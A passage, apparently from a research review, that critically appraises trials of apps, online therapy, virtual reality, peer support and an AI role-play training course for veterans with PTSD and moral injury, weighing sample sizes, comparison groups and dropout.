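Renew is a VA app that asks people to face the memory of their trauma. McLean (2022), in *The Effects of an Exposure-Based Mobile App on Symptoms of Posttraumatic Stress*, describes its two main activities. In the first, users write or dictate an account of their worst traumatic event for at least 20 minutes. In the second, they list situations they have been avoiding, rank them by difficulty and work through them. They rate their distress from 0 to 100 before and after each exercise. Users can also invite friends or relatives, who get a notification when the user makes progress and can send encouragement.

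The Renew trial enrolled 93 veterans, 69% of them women. A third used the app alone for six weeks, a third used it with messages from a research assistant, and a third waited. Scores on the PCL-5, a measure of PTSD symptoms, fell by 6.1 points among the app users and by 1.8 among those waiting. The effect size was –0.39, where a negative value means that symptoms fell more with the app. This is larger than the effect of PTSD Coach with a clinician, but a waitlist is an easier comparison to beat, and with so few people the difference between the groups could well be due to chance (*P* = 0.29). When the waitlist group later got the app, their scores fell by 10 points. In a study without a comparison group, researchers might have attributed that whole drop to Renew.

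Most users did very little exposure. Over the six weeks, the median time spent on exposure exercises was 41 minutes for those using the app alone and 27 minutes for those with a research assistant. A single writing exercise should take at least 20 minutes. A software fault also crashed the app for some users whenever they opened the activity for avoided situations, and the developers did not fix it until halfway through the study. The trial therefore tested brief exposure more than a full course.

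The research assistants' messages did not help. They included encouragement, such as "Great job staying focused on recovery!", and reminders after a week of inactivity. Veterans who got these messages used the app no more than the others. Their PTSD scores fell by 4 points, compared with 8.5 points among veterans who did not get the messages, although that difference could also be due to chance. McLean suggests that encouragement from a stranger may have little effect. Veterans who added more friends and relatives did use the app more, but they may have been more motivated to begin with.

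### Mindfulness apps

Mindfulness Coach, another free app for veterans, produced a larger effect in a much weaker trial. Wielgosz, Walser and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical benefits of self-guided mindfulness coach mobile app use for veterans*, assigned 173 veterans with PTSD to the app or a waitlist for eight weeks. Among those who completed the study, PCL-5 scores improved by about 9 points more with the app (*d* = –0.69). But only 19 app users and 37 people on the waitlist completed it. The researchers lost the other two-thirds, some through technical faults but most through dropout.

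If veterans who found the app useless were less likely to answer the final questionnaire, the results from the remaining 19 would make it look better than it is. The researchers tested for this bias and found no sign of it. Such tests can compare only what people reported before they left, not how they were doing afterwards. Heavier users improved more, but that may be because people who were getting better kept using the app.

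Mind Guide, which combines mindfulness with brief advice on alcohol, did better against a tougher comparison, an active stress management programme. *Effects of a mobile mindfulness smartphone app on posttraumatic stress disorder symptoms* (2025) reports a pilot trial of 201 veterans who had served since September 2001 and screened positive for both PTSD and alcohol problems. At 16 weeks, PTSD symptoms had fallen more in the Mind Guide group than in the comparison group (*d* = –0.36), but drinking had not. Mind Guide users logged in 31 times on average and spent more than five hours in the app, about three times as long as the typical Renew user. This pilot is the best evidence here that an app can reduce PTSD symptoms in veterans by more than attention and hope alone.

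An earlier trial shows that the attention participants receive can easily account for their improvement. In the trial, 144 service members with moderate PTSD symptoms received a set of apps. Half then followed a six-week cognitive behavioural programme that encouraged them to use the apps, and the other half got a daily inspirational text message. Both groups improved, and neither improved more than the other.

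### Online trauma therapy with a therapist

Some online programmes deliver a course of trauma therapy through a website, with a therapist guiding the patient. Niemeyer, Knaevelsrud and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of an internet-based intervention for service members*, tested one in the German armed forces and reviewed the three earlier randomised trials in military samples, all American. The first tested DESTRESS, which had six writing assignments about the traumatic memory and the patient's beliefs about it. The second tested a programme that used homework and telephone support instead of writing. The third tested Vets Prevail, which had lessons, game-like storylines and live chat with other veterans but no exposure.

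| Programme | Comparison | Effect on PTSD (*d*) | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| DESTRESS, with writing | Another active programme | 0.41 after treatment; 0.10 at three months; 0.95 at six months | 30% |
| DESTRESS, revised for primary care | Usual care | 0.23 after treatment; 0.47 at 12 weeks; 0.08 at 18 weeks | 65% did not complete treatment |
| Vets Prevail | Usual care | 0.42 after treatment | 20% |
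| German writing therapy | None, after the researchers merged the groups | No significant change | 32% |

The effects after treatment were all small. The benefit of DESTRESS disappeared at three months but was large at six, which probably reflects chance or missing participants rather than the treatment itself. Demand for the revised version may have been low, since about half of the 491 patients the researchers approached refused to take part.

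Soldiers in the German programme were asked to write ten essays in five weeks, spending about 45 minutes on each. The first three covered their lives up to the trauma. In the next four, they described the event in the first person and present tense, concentrating on the most painful parts. In the last three, they wrote to themselves as they were just after the event and tried to correct unrealistic beliefs, including those behind guilt and shame. A therapist replied within one working day, adapting a standard template to what the soldier had written.

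Niemeyer and colleagues needed about 100 participants to compare the treatment with a waitlist. They screened 89 people and had only 37 left when treatment was due to start. Six of those never began, ten dropped out, and 21 finished. The researchers therefore combined the treatment and waitlist groups and looked only at change over time. CAPS-5 scores fell by between 1 and 2.4 points, depending on how the researchers filled in the missing data. Four of the ten who dropped out said they would rather see someone in person. Participants also had to travel to a military hospital in Berlin for assessments, sometimes overnight, which removed much of the convenience and privacy that online treatment is meant to offer. The trial shows how hard such a programme can be to deliver in an army, but it was too small to show whether the therapy works.

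The strongest trial of guided online therapy was British, and its participants were not specifically veterans. It tested Spring, an online course of trauma-focused cognitive behavioural therapy with a therapist's support, developed at Cardiff University. Lewis (2024), one of Spring's researchers, describes the trial of 196 adults with mild to moderate PTSD. Half had up to 12 face-to-face sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, and half used Spring with up to three hours of a therapist's time plus brief check-ins. On the CAPS-5 at 16 weeks, Spring was *non-inferior* to face-to-face therapy, meaning it was not worse by more than a small margin fixed in advance. More than 80% of people in both groups no longer had PTSD by then, according to the health technology news site HTN.

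Spring matched face-to-face trauma therapy, a proven treatment, with perhaps a quarter of the therapist's time. But everyone in the trial had PTSD from a single traumatic event, and a soldier who has deployed three times may have been through several. The Health Research Authority's *ADVANCE 1.0*, a British research summary, notes that many veterans have more complex problems and respond less well to standard treatments. NHS Wales already uses Spring, including with some veterans.

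The Cardiff team has since adapted the programme with veterans' help. *Digital guided therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) for military veterans* describes a pilot with ten patients of the Welsh veterans' service. Cardiff University's *New PTSD therapy for military veterans* (2026) reports significant falls in PTSD, anxiety and depression. The pilot had no comparison group, and the team planned to follow it with a small randomised trial.

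### Does guidance matter more than content?

Digital treatments for PTSD seem to work better with guidance. *Effectiveness of digital interventions for eight mental disorders* (Harrer, Miguel and colleagues, 2025) combined 15 trials of these treatments. Guided treatments had an effect of 0.67 compared with waitlists, usual care and other inactive controls, measured in Hedges' *g*, which is almost the same as *d* but corrects for small samples. Unguided treatments had an effect of 0.19, with a margin of error from –0.35 to 0.74, so they could be anything from slightly harmful to as good as guided ones.

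The figure for unguided treatment is based on only three comparisons. Ten of the 15 trials used a waitlist as the control, and only one of the 15 had a low risk of bias. Harrer and colleagues rate the certainty of the PTSD evidence as very low. They included only trials that confirmed each person's diagnosis by interview. This excluded the main trials of PTSD Coach and Renew, which admitted people based on a questionnaire score, so the average for unguided treatment leaves out some apps that veterans use.

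*Digital health applications for the treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder*, a German review, reports the two main results of a different pooled analysis, which covered only PTSD apps used without a therapist. Users showed a moderate improvement of 0.55 from before to after, but the effect compared with a waitlist was only 0.09, which is close to zero. Most of the improvement would therefore have happened without the apps. The review also cites effects for online PTSD programmes of 0.71 against a waitlist or little treatment and 0.36 against active alternatives such as education or writing tasks. These figures come from different sets of trials, but the drop is about what one would expect if comparison with a waitlist exaggerates a tool's benefit.

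Comparisons between guided and unguided trials can mislead because the programmes also differ in content. Spring and the German programme had patients work through the trauma itself, while PTSD Coach teaches coping skills. Some of the advantage of guided treatment may therefore come from this difference rather than from the guidance.

A fairer test is to give everyone the same programme and randomly assign who gets guidance. A pilot with 20 veterans compared PTSD Coach with and without a clinician's coaching. Both groups improved, and the difference favoured coaching (*d* = 0.54), but 20 people are too few for a firm conclusion. In the Renew trial, messages from a research assistant made no difference. But those messages offered congratulations, which is far less help than a clinician gives by looking at a patient's scores and suggesting what to try next. For depression, Harrer and colleagues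 describe trials comparing guided and unguided versions of the same programme. The added benefit of guidance in those trials was between 0.27 and 0.48, which would be useful if it carries over to PTSD.

PE Coach is a VA app that gives patients in prolonged exposure therapy their homework between sessions. TrialX's *Evaluation of the PE Coach Mobile Application Among Veterans With PTSD* describes a plan to enrol 124 veterans. All will have 8 to 15 weekly therapy sessions and the same homework, which half will do through the app and half with paper handouts and an audio recorder. The main outcome is daily functioning, and interviewers who do not know which group a veteran is in will assess PTSD. The trial (NCT04959695) was still listed as recruiting in May 2026, so therapists who use PE Coach do not yet know whether it works better than the handouts and recorder.

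### Guilt in the PTSD trials

These trials offer almost no evidence about guilt or moral injury. Niemeyer and colleagues gave participants a moral injury questionnaire but published results only for PTSD and anxiety. The other researchers reported mainly on PTSD, depression, functioning or drinking. Two of the PCL-5's 20 questions cover blame and feelings such as guilt, and they account for at most 8 of its 80 points. A veteran's score could improve by 15 points through changes such as better sleep, fewer nightmares and no longer jumping at noises, even if he felt as guilty as before.

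A fall in distress also cannot show what a coping tool does for someone with moral injury. Suppose the checkpoint soldier does his breathing exercise before driving his daughter to football. The tool has helped him do something he had been avoiding for years. If he instead does the exercise after handing his wife the car keys, it has only made staying at home more comfortable. In either case he would report less distress to the app, and it would encourage him to keep using the exercise.

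## Trials of digital programmes aimed at moral injury

Few digital programmes target moral injury itself, and most of these require a therapist or group leader. The exception is MOVED, an online course that veterans complete alone. The trials have been too small to show whether any of these programmes reduces moral injury.

### MOVED

MOVED relies on *moral elevation*, the uplifted feeling people can get from seeing someone else do good. It may bring goosebumps or a lump in the throat, and a wish to do something similar. The developers hoped it would counter the distrust, numbness and withdrawal that often follow trauma. *Moral Elevation Online Intervention for Veterans Experiencing Distress* (McGuire, Howard and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of the programme with 48 American veterans of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. All scored at least 33 on the PCL-5 and reported distress about a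 potentially morally injurious event. The threshold for distress was low, since veterans could qualify by slightly agreeing that one such event troubled them.

Half the veterans got MOVED, which had two sessions a week for four weeks. Each of the first four sessions showed a short video. The videos featured a bus driver who cooks for homeless people, a father and son who race in marathons together, a former child soldier who disarms land mines, and a veteran who provides tiny homes for other veterans. In the last four sessions, the veterans recalled something good they had seen someone do. After each video or memory, they typed their reactions and took on a goal for the next few days. The other half only filled in surveys about their mood and social life on the same schedule.

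MOVED directs veterans' attention to other people's virtues and then to their own values. It doesn't involve disputing their guilt or having them disclose what they did. The checkpoint soldier might see the man disarming mines as an example of how to make amends, or as proof that other people are better than he is. Some veterans reacted badly to the videos, which reminded them of their isolation or of a traumatic event. A Black veteran said that the videos were hard to relate to and that he rarely saw such things in his community. Average elevation after the exercises was 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, below the researchers' target of 2.

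Fifteen of the 24 veterans assigned to MOVED completed all eight sessions, and four never completed the first. Sixteen people in the MOVED group and 20 in the survey group returned the final questionnaires.

| Average change over the trial | MOVED | Surveys only |
|---|---|---|
| PTSD symptoms (PCL-5) | –17.7 (*d* = 1.44) | –9.1 (*d* = 0.78) |
| Moral injury distress (scale of 17 to 85) | –0.2 (*d* = 0.01) | –3.7 (*d* = 0.51) |
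| Helpful behaviour towards others (scale of 16 to 80) | –1.3 (*d* = 0.08) | +0.1 (*d* = 0.01) |
| Psychological quality of life | +1.2 (*d* = 0.74) | +0.4 (*d* = 0.25) |

The effect sizes in the table describe change within each group, so they overstate what the programme did. Veterans who only filled in surveys improved by 9 points on the PCL-5. Part of that drop may be due to a change in the questionnaire, which covered the past month at the start and the past week at the end. Some veterans may also have been getting other treatment, which the trial allowed. The better estimate of MOVED's effect on PTSD is the difference between the groups, about 9 points.

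Moral injury distress fell only in the group that got no treatment, which surprised McGuire and colleagues. They suggest that this could be random error, the tendency of high scores to move back towards the average, or a benefit from answering questions about one's symptoms. The last two explanations would apply equally to the MOVED group, which answered the same surveys, so they don't explain why its scores didn't change. The researchers also think MOVED may have needed to address moral injury more directly.

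Helpful behaviour didn't change in either group, although elevation is supposed to inspire it. The researchers had planned to check veterans' own reports against ratings from a friend or relative, but only nine friends or relatives completed the final survey. Social distancing during the pandemic may also have given veterans fewer chances to help others.

### What 24 people per group can show

A trial of this size, with 24 people in each group, gives an imprecise estimate of the effect. The standard error of the difference between the groups is √(1/24 + 1/24), or 0.29 standard deviations, and the 95% margin of error is about twice that, or ±0.57. If such a trial found a medium effect of 0.5, the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between –0.07 (slightly harmful) and 1.07 (very large). With only the 16 and 20 people who finished the MOVED trial, the margin grows to ±0.66.

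Small trials also tend to miss modest benefits. If a programme's true effect were 0.28, the same as that of clinician-supported PTSD Coach on the PCL-5, a trial with 24 people per group would have only about a one-in-six chance of finding a statistically significant benefit. Any significant benefit it found would be an overestimate, because the observed effect would have to be nearly 0.6 to reach significance in a trial that small. A trial would need about 200 people per group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.28.

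The published averages and test statistics for MOVED give similarly wide margins. Its advantage on the PCL-5 could be from half a point to 17 points. On moral injury, the true difference could range from about 11 points in favour of the surveys to 4 points in favour of MOVED, so the trial doesn't show that watching the videos is worse for moral injury than filling in surveys. These margins also don't account for the eight people in the MOVED group who are missing from the results and may have fared worse than those who stayed.

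In interviews, many MOVED participants said they liked being able to do the sessions in their own time, and some found it easier to be honest online. Most also wanted some contact with a therapist, and participants commonly asked for the programme to deal directly with traumatic and morally injurious events.

### The next version of MOVED

The developers responded by dropping moral injury as a target. In *Adapting MOVED as a web-based moral elevation intervention for veterans with PTSD*, McGuire, Riera and Lascano (2025) say the new version focuses only on PTSD and that they will pursue other treatments for moral injury. They revised the programme with advice from three veterans, four clinicians and three researchers. It now has five videos instead of four, a list of goals to choose from, and text-message reminders.

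The advisers rejected a proposal to add one phone call with a therapist. The clinicians and researchers worried that some veterans would not open up in a single call, and that others would reveal too much and then get no follow-up. The veterans thought a scheduled call could feel forced. The developers decided to let users request a referral instead. Participants in the pilot had asked for military vocabulary, such as calling a goal an "objective", but the advisers rejected this too, with one veteran saying "Don't try to bring the military side into it".

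A larger trial will compare the new version with another self-guided online course of the same length. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of a Web-Based Moral Elevation Intervention for Veterans* gives a target of 250 veterans. According to Syfrah (2025), a site that republishes trial registrations, the comparison course offers information about PTSD symptoms and resources for managing related stress. This is a much fairer comparison than surveys alone. With 125 people per group, the margin of error would fall to about ±0.25 if nobody drops out. Syfrah lists PTSD, quality of life and social functioning as the main outcomes and moral injury as a secondary one. Enrolment was due to start in June 2026, and the final assessments for the main outcomes are planned for June 2029.

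Even a clear result on moral injury from this trial would be hard to interpret. The trial requires veterans to have a PTSD diagnosis but doesn't require moral injury or even exposure to a potentially morally injurious event. If many start with low moral injury scores, the programme can't lower them much.

### The Dutch module

The online module for Dutch veterans and police officers deals with guilt far more directly than MOVED. Ter Heide and colleagues built it between February 2021 and February 2022 from parts of seven existing treatments, including adaptive disclosure, Impact of Killing and ACT. It is for patients at a specialist trauma centre, who use it alongside face-to-face therapy. Most of them have PTSD that did not respond to earlier treatment or came back afterwards.

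The module combines all three approaches to guilt. Patients first learn about moral injury and their own moral code, and then write about what happened. In the fourth chapter, they examine possible errors in their thinking, such as hindsight bias and an exaggerated sense of responsibility. In the fifth, they hold a dialogue with a compassionate moral authority, in writing, in imagination or in person. The remaining chapters cover mindfulness, forgiveness and acting on one's values. The checkpoint soldier would therefore question his belief that he murdered the family before he reached the material on forgiveness, and his therapist could read and respond to what he had written.

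To make the module readable for people in distress, the developers kept sentences to 15 words and explained difficult terms. In the videos, a male veteran and a female police officer, both treated for moral injury, describe their experiences. The developers wanted these accounts to be specific enough for patients to recognise themselves but general enough not to upset them.

Most of the 15 people who assessed the draft still thought that some parts could be upsetting, especially the videos and the writing assignment. They considered this acceptable if patients could reach their therapist between appointments. Some warned that self-forgiveness might seem so hard to achieve that the chapter would discourage people. The developers added more safety instructions, explained privacy more fully, shortened the role-play videos and gave more attention to betrayal. They later thought they should have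 involved patients more actively from the start, and planned a feasibility study with patients next.

One experiment suggests that some people can work on guilt without a therapist. Williamson and colleagues describe a six-hour self-forgiveness workbook that 102 university students used on their own. Among those who had wronged someone, self-forgiveness rose and self-condemnation fell, and people who saw their offence as more serious improved more. An app could easily deliver the same exercises, but results from students who have hurt another person are weak evidence of how veterans who have killed someone would respond.

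### An online mindfulness group

Mindfulness to Manage Moral Injury is a seven-week course that a clinician leads live online. Its developers adapted a mindfulness programme for chronic pain to address guilt and shame, and planned to try it first with a group of six veterans (ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Adaptation of Mindfulness Training to Treat Moral Injury in Veterans*). They hoped to reach veterans who avoid VA clinics or prefer an online programme (Kelley, Strowger and colleagues, 2022, *Mindfulness to Manage Moral Injury*).

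*The therapeutic role of self-transcendence in moral injury recovery* explains that the course trains people to notice their thoughts and feelings without judging them. The course doesn't dispute guilt. The checkpoint soldier would practise noticing "I murdered that family" as a thought that comes and goes. The group also discusses moral injury and practises compassion towards oneself and others, which gives participants some opportunity to disclose their experiences.

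Kelley, Bravo and colleagues (2025) randomised 56 veterans, half to the mindfulness course and half to an online education and support group. Attendance was almost the same in both, averaging just under five of the seven sessions. Across the two groups, 82% of participants came at least once and 45% came to every session. Veterans were more satisfied with the mindfulness course (*d* = 0.66).

That article's summary gives no results for moral injury, but an earlier version of the paper does. Kelley, Bravo and colleagues (2024), in *Using Mindfulness to Manage Moral Injury in Veterans*, found that the mindfulness group had larger reductions than the support group in moral injury, shame, problems with daily functioning, and distress over other people's wrongs, such as betrayal. The difference between groups accounted for about 12% of the variation in how moral injury scores changed, which corresponds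 to a *d* of roughly 0.7.

This is the most encouraging result from any of these programmes, partly because the comparison group also got seven weeks of meetings and attention. But with 21 people in one group and 19 in the other, the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.4. The analysis also left out 16 of the 56 veterans because it included only those who had attended at least one session and completed the surveys before and after the course. Excluding people after randomisation can make the groups differ in ways unrelated to the treatment. Williamson and colleagues wrote in their 2025 review that it was unclear whether the fall in moral injury was statistically significant.

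### Virtual reality

3MDR uses virtual reality to help people talk about memories they have been avoiding. The patient walks on a treadmill in front of a large screen, with a therapist standing alongside. Before the session, the patient chooses music and seven images that represent what happened. As each image appears, the patient describes it and the memories, feelings and physical sensations it brings up. A ball with changing numbers then moves across the screen, and the patient reads the numbers aloud. The developers think that doing two things at once while a memory is active may make the memory less intense. Treatment takes six weekly sessions of 90 minutes.

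In *Moving Forward from Moral Injury* (2023), Smith-MacDonald, Jones and colleagues studied 3MDR in Canadian service members and veterans with combat-related PTSD that had not responded to at least two treatments. They argue that it may suit moral injury because it makes avoidance difficult and focuses more on emotion than on whether beliefs are accurate. They planned for 20 people in the treatment group and 20 on a waitlist, but pandemic restrictions stopped the study before they collected any waitlist data. Of the 17 people recruited, 11 completed treatment and follow-up.

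Over six months, participants' moral injury scores tended to rise and fall with their PTSD, depression and anxiety scores. Smith-MacDonald and colleagues suggest that unresolved moral injury may help explain why some people's PTSD doesn't respond to treatment. But the results would look similar if PTSD were making the moral injury worse, or if people scored worse on every questionnaire during a bad month. Because everyone in the study had treatment-resistant PTSD, the study also can't show whether moral injury is more common among such patients than among those who respond to treatment.

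Reviewers have interpreted the results differently. *Virtual realities, real recoveries*, a review of 3MDR, describes significant reductions in PTSD and links them to a decrease in moral injury. Williamson and colleagues consider it unclear whether symptoms fell significantly. Without a comparison with the waitlist group, even a clear fall in symptoms would be weak evidence that the treatment works.

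In the recordings and interviews, participants described putting their reactions to the war in a "black box" so they could carry on with the job. One had spent two weeks cleaning up after a traumatic event and felt abandoned by the military afterwards. This person came to think they might have been there to give somebody some dignity in death, and this had helped.

3MDR does little to improve access to treatment. Patients in this study had to travel to a rehabilitation hospital that had the equipment, and a therapist attended every session.

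### Motivational feedback for one veteran

The newest study to connect software with moral injury, *Supplementing the Interference Preservation Hypothesis With Motivational Interviewing–Based Feedback* (McDaniel, Haun and colleagues, 2026), tested a way of teaching programming. It enrolled one veteran from a university in a fairly rural part of the American Midwest in an online course on data science and machine learning. The course gave automated feedback in the style of motivational interviewing, a counselling method that uses empathy and open questions to strengthen a person's own reasons to change. When the veteran answered incorrectly, the feedback acknowledged the reasoning behind the answer and gave a hint without revealing the correct one.

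The veteran scored 90% on a ten-question test, read the feedback, and scored 100% on the same test, an improvement of one question. The veteran had also scored 100% on the last five quizzes before this feedback began, so there was little left to improve.

The researchers measured moral injury only once, before the course, by asking how many sessions of a hypothetical healing service the veteran would buy as the price rose. The veteran wanted the maximum of 60 at each of the first eight prices and stopped buying only at $10,240, which the researchers took as a sign of severe moral injury. The feedback didn't address guilt, values or what had happened during the veteran's military service. The study shows that a veteran with severe moral injury can finish a demanding online course, but it didn't test whether the software helped with the injury.

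### Larger trials and chatbots

Outside the military, a completed randomised trial found that an online programme can lower moral injury scores. In *Online Well-Being Group Coaching Program for Women Physician Trainees*, scores fell by 5.6 points with coaching and 0.9 points without it. The confidence interval for the difference was 2.4 to 7.0 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the programme was group coaching for trainee doctors, and the result may not apply to software used alone or to guilt about killing.

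Another large trial will test therapy that people deliver, possibly remotely. Tundra Space's *Comparing Two Moral Injury Treatments* describes a plan to compare ACT for moral injury with present-centred therapy in 180 veterans who deployed to a war zone. The researchers will also study what would help or hinder the VA in offering ACT through its clinics or a national telehealth hub. Other teams are testing prevention. Williamson and colleagues mention trials of virtual reality training in which staff rehearse ethically difficult situations before facing them at work, but the trials had not finished when the review appeared.

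None of the digital programmes for moral injury described above uses an LLM. The table of treatments in the review by Williamson and colleagues includes no chatbots of any kind. The review came out in October 2025 and did not aim to be exhaustive, so it can't rule out a completed randomised trial of an LLM chatbot with moral injury as an outcome.

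## Peer and chaplain support, with and without software

The checkpoint soldier might tell another veteran something he has never told a therapist. Peer supporters have been through similar experiences, and they may be trained staff, volunteers, or fellow members of a forum. Software can help train peer supporters and put veterans in touch with them. It is harder to defend the claim that a chatbot could take a peer's place.

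### Why a peer might help

Gray and colleagues doubted that a civilian therapist had the authority to tell a soldier he wasn't to blame. Another soldier may have more authority, because someone who has stood at a checkpoint knows how short three seconds is. In *It's more than a ride*, a study of veterans leaving prison, one participant valued having a supporter who had "walked in my shoes". Shared experience probably matters at least as much when the trauma involves killing in war, though the study wasn't about that.

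A veteran may also worry less about shocking a peer. In *I once made my VA therapist cry*, Elliott (2026) describes later confessing to a chatbot what he saw and did in Iraq. One speaker quoted in *Moral Injury and Recovery in Uniformed Professionals* wanted a friend or colleague who would keep quiet and "let you empty 4 h worth of pain". Another advised supporters to keep showing up.

The third reason is specific to moral injury. A man who thinks he is a murderer may believe that decent people would reject him if they knew what he had done. Acceptance by other soldiers is evidence against this, because they hold the standards he thinks he broke. *Exploring the Role of Social Connection in Interventions With Military Veterans*, a review of PTSD programmes, describes a "fictive kinship" among veterans that helps them motivate one another.

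The same authority can also do harm. If the soldier fired in anger, his old squad might tell him that the driver should have stopped, and he would find this false comfort harder to dismiss than a therapist's. If he had only three seconds to decide, one harsh reply from a veteran could confirm his worst belief. Untrained peers may not know how to respond to a confession, and a group whose members have all given up on treatment can persuade a newcomer to give up too. Other people's stories may also bring back his own memories. A woman whose superior assaulted her may feel least safe talking in a veterans' forum.

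Trials of peer support in general have found small benefits. *The effectiveness of peer support for individuals with mental illness* combined 28 randomised trials with 4,152 participants. Peer support improved symptoms and related clinical outcomes by 0.19 standard deviations and personal recovery by 0.15, but had no clear effect on daily functioning. These averages cover many illnesses and kinds of support, so they are only a rough guide for veterans with moral injury. *Social Support Interventions and Post‐Trauma Psychopathology in High‐Risk Professionals*, a review of programmes for people in dangerous jobs, found none that had tested peer support separately from the rest of the programme.

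### Peers who coach app users

One trial was designed to isolate that contribution. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluation of a Mobile Phone App for Veterans With PTSD*, it randomised 101 veterans to PTSD Coach alone or to the app plus coaching messages from a veteran peer, a clinical psychologist or an automated system. In all three coached groups, the messages were to draw on the veteran's survey answers and app use to comment on recent progress, explain coping strategies and recommend what to do over the next few days.

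The comparison between peer and automated coaching could have shown whether software can do this part of a peer's job. The main outcomes were PTSD symptoms, functioning and how many times veterans used the app over eight weeks. The trial finished in March 2019, but the registry record reproduced by Syfrah, last updated in April 2019, contains no results. The researchers do not appear to have published any since.

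Even with results, the trial could have detected only large differences, because each group had about 25 people. The record also lists participants as blinded but doesn't include what the researchers told them about their coach. This matters because a peer's military service could reassure participants only if they knew about it.

Peers can also support more demanding treatment. *A pilot randomized controlled trial of online written exposure therapy* (2024) assigned 124 veterans with PTSD symptoms to recount their trauma either in writing or aloud, over four to eight online sessions. Each veteran chatted online with a peer coach before and after the sessions. PTSD symptoms fell substantially over time (*d* = 1.35), but both groups had peer coaches, so the trial can't show whether the coaches helped. Half the veterans never started treatment, which suggests that offering a peer coach isn't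 enough to get many veterans to begin.

### Peers alongside automated lessons

*Vets prevail online intervention reduces PTSD and depression in veterans* (2015) reports a trial of Vets Prevail, the online course with live veteran chat, in which 209 veterans got the programme and 94 did not. At the 12-week follow-up, PTSD scores had fallen by 5.5 points with the programme and by 1 point without it. Depression also improved more with the programme (*d* = 0.56). The veterans had mild to moderate symptoms and averaged about 34 years old, so the result may not apply to older or more severely ill veterans. Because the comparison group got neither the lessons nor the peer chat, the benefit could have come from either.

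*Brief Peer-Supported Web-Based Skills Training in Affective and Interpersonal Regulation* (2024), a later trial on the same platform, tested webSTAIR, a six-module course in handling emotions and relationships. The researchers assigned 117 veterans to the course and 61 to a waitlist. PCL-5 scores fell by about 7 points with the course and by less than 1 point on the waitlist (*d* = 0.43). However, 47% of the course group and 21% of the waitlist group missed the assessment after treatment, so the researchers estimated many of the scores.

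The course prompted veterans to message a peer coach at the end of each module, but nearly half never exchanged a message. At first, veterans had to chat with a coach before they could move on to the next module. After the coaches' hours were cut, veterans could skip the chat.

| | Chat required (31 veterans) | Chat optional (40 veterans) |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanged no messages | 32% | 70% |
| Average modules completed, out of 7 including the welcome module | 2.5 | 4.1 |
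| Finished the course | 19% | 40% |

Requiring contact may have put people off, but the two groups joined at different times, so other things could also have changed. Veterans who exchanged more messages did not improve more. This is weak evidence against peer support, because the groups were small and veterans who were struggling may have written more often. The researchers also could not read the chats, which may have been mostly about technical problems.

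The course offered little of what makes a peer valuable to someone with moral injury. Veterans had to start each conversation, might wait up to 24 hours for a reply and could not expect the same coach next time. The checkpoint soldier would have had little chance to find out whether someone who knew what he had done would keep talking to him.

### Online communities

An online community gives people more time to get to know one another. Togetherall, formerly Big White Wall, is an anonymous forum staffed by professionals around the clock. The RAF's *Community & Support News* says it is free for serving members of the British armed forces. Veterans and relatives aged 16 or over can also join free through the company's partnership with the Ministry of Defence and NHS England, and more than 18,000 have done so, according to Togetherall's *Free mental health support for UK Armed Forces veterans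 & family members*. Moderators may ask for identifying details if they are seriously concerned about someone's safety.

Australia has a similar service called Shoulder to Shoulder. The Australian Department of Veterans' Affairs' *New online community for veterans and veteran families* describes two anonymous forums, one for veterans and one for families and carers, both moderated by mental health professionals. The separation could matter to a veteran who doesn't want to describe a killing where somebody's wife or son might read it.

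The evidence that Togetherall helps is mostly the company's own. Togetherall's *Meeting the Unique Mental Health Needs of the UK Military* reports that 88% of armed forces members noticed an improvement in their mental health. The company doesn't say how many people answered or how it chose them, and it had no comparison group. Members who found the forum useless also had less reason to stay and answer questions.

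Independent research on forums is more informative, although it isn't specific to the military. *Impacts of Using Peer Online Forums in Mental Health* drew on a survey of 791 people, 52 interviews and posts from seven forums. The effects were largely positive, and forums worked better when they were easy to navigate, felt safe to post in and had well-trained moderators. Trial results have been less consistent. *Understanding the Impacts of Online Mental Health Peer Support Forums* cites some trials that found improvements in mood or compassion and others that found no significant difference in well-being.

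*Understanding Safety in Online Mental Health Forums* identifies two separate problems. Members may come across distressing posts, instructions for self-harm or bad medical advice, and they may not feel safe enough to post. Even when moderators remove dangerous posts, they can't make other members respond well to a confession.

Anonymity makes confession easier for someone with moral injury. Nobody can connect the checkpoint soldier's post with his name. But even if strangers accept him under a username, he can still believe that the people who know him would not. A forum may therefore work best as a place to practise telling the story before he tells someone he knows.

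### Training peers with a simulated veteran

HomeTeam, a free online course from the software company ReflexAI, lets veterans who want to help other veterans practise what to say with an AI system that plays a veteran. ReflexAI's *HomeTeam FAQs* describes four modules of 15 to 30 minutes each, covering how to show support, talk about suicide, keep someone safe and find further help. The company built the course with veterans and independent clinicians, and it is not affiliated with the VA.

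Trainees exchange text messages with "Blake", a simulated character whom Fox News describes as a 35-year-old Marine veteran from Colorado Springs. In one exercise, Blake says he has trouble sleeping, then that a friend from the service has died. The trainee has to keep him talking and, when he hints at not wanting to exist, ask directly about suicide. A clumsy question that might end a conversation with a real veteran does no harm in the exercise.

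ReflexAI gives two conflicting versions of a statistic in its case for the course. Callery (2024), a co-founder of the company, writes in *Celebrating Veterans Day and reflecting on HomeTeam's anniversary* that only 25% of veterans feel prepared to support another veteran or accept such support. The company's FAQ page gives 25% as the share who do *not* feel confident. The first version would suggest a much greater need for training. Callery also reports that Sound Off, an anonymous peer support service, uses HomeTeam to train new volunteers.

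The best available test comes from the US Army's Walter Reed research institute. In *Leveraging AI for Clinician and Service Member Suicide Prevention Training*, Penix-Smith, Allotey-Addo and colleagues gave the course to 15 clinicians and 37 service members, mostly medics and mental health technicians. About half agreed that the role plays were helpful and realistic and made them more confident. Some thought the exchanges lacked the depth of human conversation, or that Blake was too willing to discuss suicide. Many wanted more detailed feedback.

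Without a comparison group, the study can't show whether HomeTeam works better than ordinary training, and it didn't test whether trainees later supported anyone better. The course also focuses on suicide risk rather than guilt, so a supporter could learn to ask about suicidal thoughts and still not know how to answer "I murdered that family". A version for moral injury would need a character who resists reassurance and reveals whether there was a warning shot only if the trainee listens for long enough.

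### What chaplains add

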